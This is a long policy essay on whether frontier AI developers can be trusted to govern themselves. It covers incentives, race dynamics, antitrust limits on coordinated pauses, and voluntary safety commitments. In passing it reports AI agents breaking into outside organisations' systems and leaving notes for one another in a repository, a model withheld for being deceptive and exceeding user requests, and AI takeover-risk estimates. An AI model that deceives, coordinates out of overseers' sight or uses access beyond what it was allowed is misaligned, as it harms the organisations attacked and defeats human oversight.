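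European law has the advantage over company policies of covering every developer that sells in the EU, including those that would rather not have a safety policy. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, and European voters elect the parliament that amends the law. Kenyans can't vote in those elections, so the accountability objection also applies to the Brussels effect, though they can at least read the law and the debates that led to it.

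A company's policy can protect users in markets that no regulator has the power or the will to police. Neither company policies nor regulators have much control over an open-weight model from a developer with no European business to lose. The European Commission could order the model off the European market, but people who had already downloaded the files would still have them.

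## Conflicts of interest inside the companies

The fifth premise of the case for self-governance is that developers will keep their own rules even when doing so costs them money. A developer's ban on helping hackers, for example, protects a hospital in Mombasa only if the developer keeps it under those conditions. Pressure from rivals makes keeping such rules harder, but even a developer with no rivals would have a reason to take too much risk, because it collects the revenue from a release while most of the loss from an accident would fall on other people. Economists call such a loss an external harm, and the usual example is a factory that saves money by letting its waste run into a river.

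### A release that pays the company but not the public

Suppose a developer finds a weakness in a new model's safeguards that would take three months to fix. If it releases the model now, it will earn an extra $400 million, and customers will gain $200 million in value beyond what they pay. But there is a 2% chance that criminals will use the weakness to shut down hospitals and payment systems, causing $50 billion of damage. Such an attack would cost the company $5 billion in lawsuits and lost business.

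| | The company | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $400 million | $600 million |
| Loss if the accident happens | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss at a 2% chance | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Result on average | $300 million better off | $400 million worse off |

The company would gain by waiting only if it expected an accident to cost it more than $20 billion, because 2% of $20 billion is the $400 million it earns by releasing now.

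Nobody in this company has to be reckless for the release to go ahead. If the managers believe the chance of an accident is 0.5%, their estimate of the expected damage falls to $250 million and the release looks good for everyone. People whose shares depend on a launch may find the lower figure easier to believe, and few outsiders know enough to correct them.

If customers gained $1.2 billion instead, releasing now would leave society as a whole $600 million better off on average, even with the 2% risk. Users often gain more from a technology than its seller can charge for, so a company that looks only at its own profit can also be too cautious. But the gain from having a model three months earlier is limited, while a catastrophe could do more damage than the company is worth, and the company can't lose more than its own value.

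### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. A draft had leaked in September. As Basu noted, citing Reuters, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same document. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of the October filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

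The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. It is better evidence of who gets protection, since an investor who reads it can decline to buy the shares, but someone who would suffer in the catastrophe cannot opt out of the risk.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Many safety researchers consider this the most dangerous thing a developer can do, so in their view Anthropic's revenue plan depends on the activity that could do the most harm to others.

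Anthropic's income also depends on a steady supply of new models that customers prefer to the alternatives. Mowshowitz attributes its slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of several Claude releases at a time when OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions that Anthropic's retention of Fable customers' data, a safety measure, has hurt sales. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and a company seeking investors has a reason to do so.

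### The warnings at OpenAI

In spring 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on security tasks. Nolan reported in August that the company's researchers had traced the break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents struggling with those tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

Months before OpenAI's models attacked outside companies, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

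OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its research. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, adds that, according to staff, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the head of information security made most day-to-day security decisions, and Altman was not deeply involved.

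Two emails from a large company don't show how often managers act on warnings, because the warnings that work rarely reach a newspaper. Better monitoring also might not have stopped the break-in. But the executives' reported reason matters for premise 5, because they cited the release date rather than arguing that the risk was small or the monitoring was good enough.

Altman has since accepted that money can distort safety decisions. He said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also want a return.

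### Staff who resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing to build systems that improve themselves. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he warned that some developers believe the technology could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Amodei has conceded much of the point. By the end of September he had called on developers to slow down together, though the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic won't do so alone.

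David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI a few weeks later carries more weight because he was close to the decisions. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing models and repairing the guardrails when something goes wrong, and that this method "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

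Robinson thinks the company's culture is more to blame than any particular rule. If he is right, neither a better framework nor a law that only required the company to follow its framework would be enough. Some readers responded online that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much they made from their shares. That is a fair request, but the money may also explain why so many warnings come from departing employees, who can afford to speak out.

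### Who inside a company can stop a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints the company's directors. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Although the dispute was not over a particular release, it showed that a board's legal control has little effect if the staff and the main investor oppose its decision.

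Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group who own no shares in the company and help choose its directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left. Neither the trust nor OpenAI's nonprofit has publicly stopped a release.

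Both companies are also public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, directors of these companies must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors legal protection if they delay a profitable model but doesn't require them to delay it, and only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024. The status has not stopped any release, though it would be hard to prove if it had.

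Board safety committees hold more direct power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has the final say on whether the company releases a model, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware lets the committee halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.

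Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and said of AI companies' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

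A company that appoints such a critic to its safety committee takes some risk with its plans. But a veto over releases comes too late to prevent the danger that worries him most, which arises during research. It would also have come too late to help Hugging Face, because the model had not been released.

Internal review teams have the best record. On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked it to do, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company based its explanation on its own tests, so the cancellation is better evidence that the testers are effective than that the committee is. Kobie (2026),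 in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, gives two earlier examples. OpenAI held back an early GPT model in 2019, and Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations.

So a developer will sometimes give up a release, as premise 5 requires, but it is less clear how much OpenAI lost by giving up GPT-6.1. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, amid a run of disclosures about its agents breaking into other organisations' systems. The testers might have had a harder time if the company had been getting less attention. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 OpenAI's staff had about a week to run the main safety tests on GPT-4o before a launch date that managers had already set. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

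Whistleblower protection can help employees warn someone with the power to stop a release, though it can't stop one itself. California's 2025 law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report. The law does not cover most other staff or protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

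Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had handled sensitive information outside company procedures. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose secrets, but argued that OpenAI had said too little about what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. Even so, employees who are unsure which disclosures are safe may now be less willing to raise an alarm.

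### Pressure from outside

In principle, liability solves the problem in the example, because a company that had to pay for all $50 billion of the damage would wait. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, so a court could collect far more than the $20 billion that would change the decision. But winning the case would be difficult, because the hospitals would have to prove that this model made the attack possible, even though a criminal chose to carry it out, and appeals could take years. If a disaster would do more damage than the whole company is worth, the threat of a lawsuit adds no deterrent.

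Internal warnings make a lawsuit against a developer easier to win. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicts that the Times report would be "Exhibit One" in any suit against OpenAI, and draws a comparison with the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a badly protected fuel tank. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, partly because of evidence that its managers had known of the weakness. The judge cut the sum to $3.5 million. Executives also learn from cases like this to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

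Customers care most about harm to themselves. A bank will avoid an agent that corrupts its records, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful for attacking others. Customers also want a model that persists when it meets an obstacle. Jain described a "trade-off" between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", and a buyer comparing two products will notice laziness first. Concern for reputation creates similar incentives, since a company's reputation suffers from the failures that become public.

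Insurers could in theory charge careless developers more, but they set prices from records of past losses, which hardly exist for frontier AI. A catastrophe that hit every policyholder at once would also bankrupt them. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

Employees have more influence than any of these groups, because developers compete fiercely for a few thousand people. Anthropic's staff used some of it when they backed Coxon in public. OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back Altman in 2023, when many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may sincerely have thought the board was wrong, but people who own part of a company share its conflict of interest, and a valuation of $1 trillion or more makes that conflict larger.

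### When developers write the rules for everyone

These conflicts suggest that government should write the rules, but the largest developers could capture the regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork. At its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion in sales a quarter, Anthropic would spend less than 0.02% of its revenue to comply. A start-up with annual sales of $20 million would spend half. A requirement to monitor how people use a model would be worse for open-weight projects, which can't see what happens after someone downloads the files. The developers who ask for such rules may be sincere. Environmental groups and eastern coal producers both wanted a scrubber requirement in 1977, for different reasons.

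Smaller companies made this complaint in 2026 about the White House's unpublished framework. In Nolan's report, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". On the left, Noah (2026) wants regulation but warns in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

The complaint about costs has good replies. Some observers told Nolan that leaving open-weight models out of the framework may help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. Legislators can exempt small firms, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. For a company just above that threshold, the $10 million would be 2% of sales, which is noticeable but unlikely to put it out of business. Government could also test small developers' models for free.

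The exemption reduces safety. As training gets cheaper, a company with little revenue will be able to build a model that once required a very large company, and if it publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them. A law could exempt small firms from paperwork but still require them to test for the worst dangers, though open-weight developers would then face the strictest duty when they release a model.

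The risk of regulatory capture is a poor argument for self-governance. The framework that small companies complained about was voluntary, and a public rulemaking would have given them the right to comment on the rules and challenge them in court. When developers write the rules alone, the biggest firms don't need to capture a regulator because they already control the drafting.

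## Competition between developers

Even a company with a strict safety committee and patient shareholders might cut safety work short if a rival was about to release a better model. If it spent three months fixing a safeguard, it might lose customers and some of its best researchers to the rival, which would leave it with less money for safety research and less influence over everyone else. Its managers could therefore sincerely believe that cutting the work short was right. Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the frontier developers in July.

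### Two companies and an outsider

Suppose companies A and B are about to train new models, and each can be careful or hurry. Points stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and its share of the harm from an accident. If both are careful, each gets 6. If both hurry, neither gets ahead and accidents become more likely, so each gets 4. If only one hurries, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 2. The table gives A's points, and the last column subtracts a penalty of 3 for hurrying.

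| | A is careful | A hurries | A hurries and pays the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is careful | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| B hurries | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Without the penalty, A does better by hurrying whatever B does. A gets 8 instead of 6 if B doesn't hurry, and 4 instead of 2 if B does. The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 4 each, although they could have had 6 each if neither had hurried.

With the penalty, A does better by being careful whatever B does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B hurries. The same is true for B, so both companies are careful, each gets 6, and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 2 would work if companies expected to be caught every time, because hurrying always gains exactly 2 points. If inspectors caught only half of violations, the penalty would have to be above 4.

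Fear of retaliation could replace the penalty if the companies expect to play many times. A would gain 2 points once by hurrying, then lose 2 points in every later round because B would stop being careful too. That would deter A if it sees at least an even chance of another round that matters. A company that expects the next model to settle the race has much less reason to fear retaliation.

Now suppose A and B have agreed on the penalty of 3, but a third company, C, has stayed out and hurries. C's progress takes 3 points from a careful company but only 1 from a hurrying one, which keeps up better. If B is careful, A now gets 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying, after the penalty. If B hurries, A gets −1 by being careful and 0 by hurrying. So A is again better off hurrying. A penalty of 5 would keep A and B careful, but each would get 3, the same as if they dropped the agreement and both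 hurried, so they would have little reason to stay in a voluntary scheme. A law could force C to join if C did business in the same country, but often could not if C operated abroad.

The risk of a shared catastrophe may not stop developers from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and any catastrophe hits every player, and finds that the players race however large the catastrophe is. Suppose companies A and B are racing, and there is a 10% chance of disaster whichever deploys first. A's expected loss from disaster is the same whether it wins or loses, so its choice affects only who gets the prize, even if the disaster would be ten times worse. This reasoning assumes that B will go ahead anyway and will be just as dangerous. The size of the disaster would matter if A's own model added to the risk, or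 if A could persuade B to wait.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At full enmity, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

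Suppose two teams each consider losing the race as bad as a disaster, and both know that A's capability is 0.1 higher than B's. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by choosing 0.39, and it would prefer a 39% chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.1, where B can no longer undercut it, and the risk of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 0.6, A could keep its safety level at 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40%.

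If neither team knows even its own capability, the teams have less reason to cut safety, because a small cut will probably not change who wins. When each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, both teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. The average risk rises to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it is the same if each knows both teams' capabilities.

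Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the danger grows with more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities. However, when enmity is milder, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. In both versions of the example, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster affects all the firms equally. If most of the damage fell on people outside the industry, a developer would have even less reason to hold back.

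Frontier developers know a great deal about each other's capabilities. They compare scores on the same public benchmarks, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the model, such a small gap leaves the leader little room for safety.

The model examines knowledge of rivals' strength and includes no inspectors, promises or penalties, so it does not show that developers should keep everything secret. A company that could check that its rivals were taking precautions would have less reason to assume they were neglecting safety, and nobody can enforce a penalty without seeing violations. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could confirm that each was keeping its promises without telling the others how good its next AI system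 was.

### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy one company's responsible practice to win back recruits and customers, implies that the points in the game are wrong. If being careful attracted talented staff worth 3 extra points, it would be the better choice whatever the other company did, as it is with the penalty.

Amodei describes how he encourages other companies to take up responsible practices. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of these practices, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

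There is independent evidence that practices spread between developers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, write that Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023, and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. California, New York and the EU then built on those frameworks in their own rules. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its reports were influenced by Anthropic's policy, and its criteria for choosing which dangers to track by Meta's framework.

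This shows that companies copied each other's documents, but they may not have done so to attract recruits. Governments were pushing companies to publish frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they got 16 companies to promise to do so. Publishing a framework also costs little compared with holding back a model. Copying may stop when it would mean delaying a model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at comparable or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a model for that purpose.

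Companies can also copy a competitor that weakens its policy. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, its two danger levels, without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. In 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

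The last condition would stop two companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since each could loosen its own only while keeping them stricter than the other's. But OpenAI's safeguards could still fall almost to the level of the least careful developer's. If OpenAI's blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 60%, the condition would let OpenAI drop to 61%. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because OpenAI itself would assess the risk, and it could decide that a second weakly protected model adds little danger once criminals can use the rival's.

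Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The table, which draws on Williams and Freund's analysis, compares the old policy with the version in force since then.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable | The promise is gone |
| If rivals are careless | Anthropic could lower its safeguards | Anthropic keeps its current safeguards but need not add the more demanding ones |
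| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | Anthropic promised to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Public goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding |
| Reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | Also a report every three to six months on overall risk, including some internal models |

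The old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any developer that had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has since moved from strong commitments that it could weaken if rivals did not match them to weaker commitments that it will add to in certain circumstances.

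Two of these circumstances could require Anthropic to delay a model that can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither applies in the game, where a close rival is careless. One careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second commitment, and the first will rarely apply while companies are only months apart. Since April the policy has made clear that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances too, though it is not required to.

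Anthropic attributes the revision to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this had not yet happened. Semafor reports that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to think it improved honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause. But they also think an actual pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report calling the risk too high while defending a release would not have the same effect. They argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

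### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to companies' doubts that their competitors would pause too. He argues that a binding agreement among the leading companies could remove those doubts but might break antitrust law.

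Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits against harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. A joint pause might fall into this group because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

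A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court would not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to frontier AI, since the people at risk are mostly not customers, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

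The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause work and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, more if they all sign contracts with the same auditor, and most if they make a formal agreement with one another. The inspections, duties to notify and penalties that would make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

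Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because some of the 2 points that A and B each gain in the game by slowing down together could come from customers. Companies that had agreed to pause could spend less on computing power and keep charging high prices for older models. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions that would prevent ordinary collusion.

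The government can give an agreement between companies different degrees of legal protection. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. In 2026 the department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Informal encouragement from officials offers no immunity. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' approval could not excuse oil companies that had manipulated the price of petrol, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. If developers used September's White House accord to limit their output together, the White House's involvement would be a weak defence.

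The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, offers stronger protection. It lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under those agreements. The government used it in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. Under state law, a private body is immune only if officials actually supervise it. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied immunity to a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market without state oversight.

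Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty if it required the pause by law, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies hope to hurt a rival.

### The appeals of 30 November

Developers' requests for outside limits grew more specific during 2026. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", and a day later Anthropic said that the world should have the option of a pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the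 Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Several leaders spoke within hours of each other on 30 November, and news coverage on 1 and 2 December treated their statements as a plea for regulation. Amodei asked Congress to require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. He also wanted independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. According to VandeHei and Allen, he suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote.

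The pause would give staff time to look for faults in a model before they could carry over to its successor. If a developer would otherwise produce a new generation every four months, and each generation depended on the one before, a pause of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to six or seven months. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days, which Amodei calls an experiment that may grow longer. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much longer he thinks a company can wait when its rivals have to wait too.

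Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human freedom and control. The company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind, but it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

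Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. In an interview that week, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture and said it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

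His criticism is fair about audits and risk assessments, unless the law exempted small companies or funded their tests. It fits the pause less well, because a company's loss would depend on how much its models contribute to its research. Anthropic says its models now speed up its research dramatically, so it would lose more than most of its rivals. A business that adapted an existing model for its own use would lose nothing if the law covered only models that advance the frontier.

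A frontier-only pause would also help followers catch up, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the leaders designed it to protect themselves. But it would narrow the leader's margin, which makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong's model. A pause for everyone would avoid this problem but keep developers in their current order. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks self-protective motives matter. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

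The appeals are weak evidence that developers have the good will premise 5 assumes. In the game, a purely selfish company would ask for a penalty on both players, because the penalty would raise its result from 4 to 6 and the company would never incur it. A company that cared about the public would ask for the same thing. Asking also carries little risk while Congress seems unlikely to act. The developers' lobbying on a detailed bill, especially one that restricted the use of AI to build better AI, would be a better test.

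The appeals are much better evidence that good will would not be enough. The people who would have to make self-governance work now want the law to bind their competitors, and Anthropic's policy is based on the view that a company can't take on the most expensive safeguards alone. This contradicts the strong conclusion that developers should set the rules instead of government, because that conclusion requires each company to keep its promises even when others break theirs. The weak conclusion needs only a conditional version of premise 5, in which developers accept a burden as long as their rivals do too.

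Preventing a race between developers requires someone who can punish a company that hurries. Amodei's plan would create such a penalty by giving government the power to block a training run. OpenAI's shared limits have no penalty yet, so a developer that didn't trust its rivals to comply would still have the same reason to hurry.

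## What developers promised and what they did

The developers who appealed to Congress on 30 November 2026 had been making voluntary promises to governments for more than three years. Their record is the most direct evidence on the fifth premise of the case for self-governance, because some of those promises were expensive to keep and no one could enforce them.

### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), each company promised to have its own staff and outside experts attack every major new model to find its faults, a practice known as red-teaming. The testers would look especially at whether the model could copy itself or help someone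 make weapons or break into computers.

The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to publish a report on each significant new model with the results of its safety tests. Other commitments covered sharing information about risks, labelling AI-generated audio and images, and research on social problems. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments alone.

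The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government emphasised that they came from China and the United Arab Emirates as well as the West. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and set thresholds in it at which a risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

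That is the most demanding promise developers have made together. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and could change its approach later as long as it explained why in public.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not. The document, formally a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", runs to two pages including the signatures, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It describes four layers of control:

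1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop the model from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

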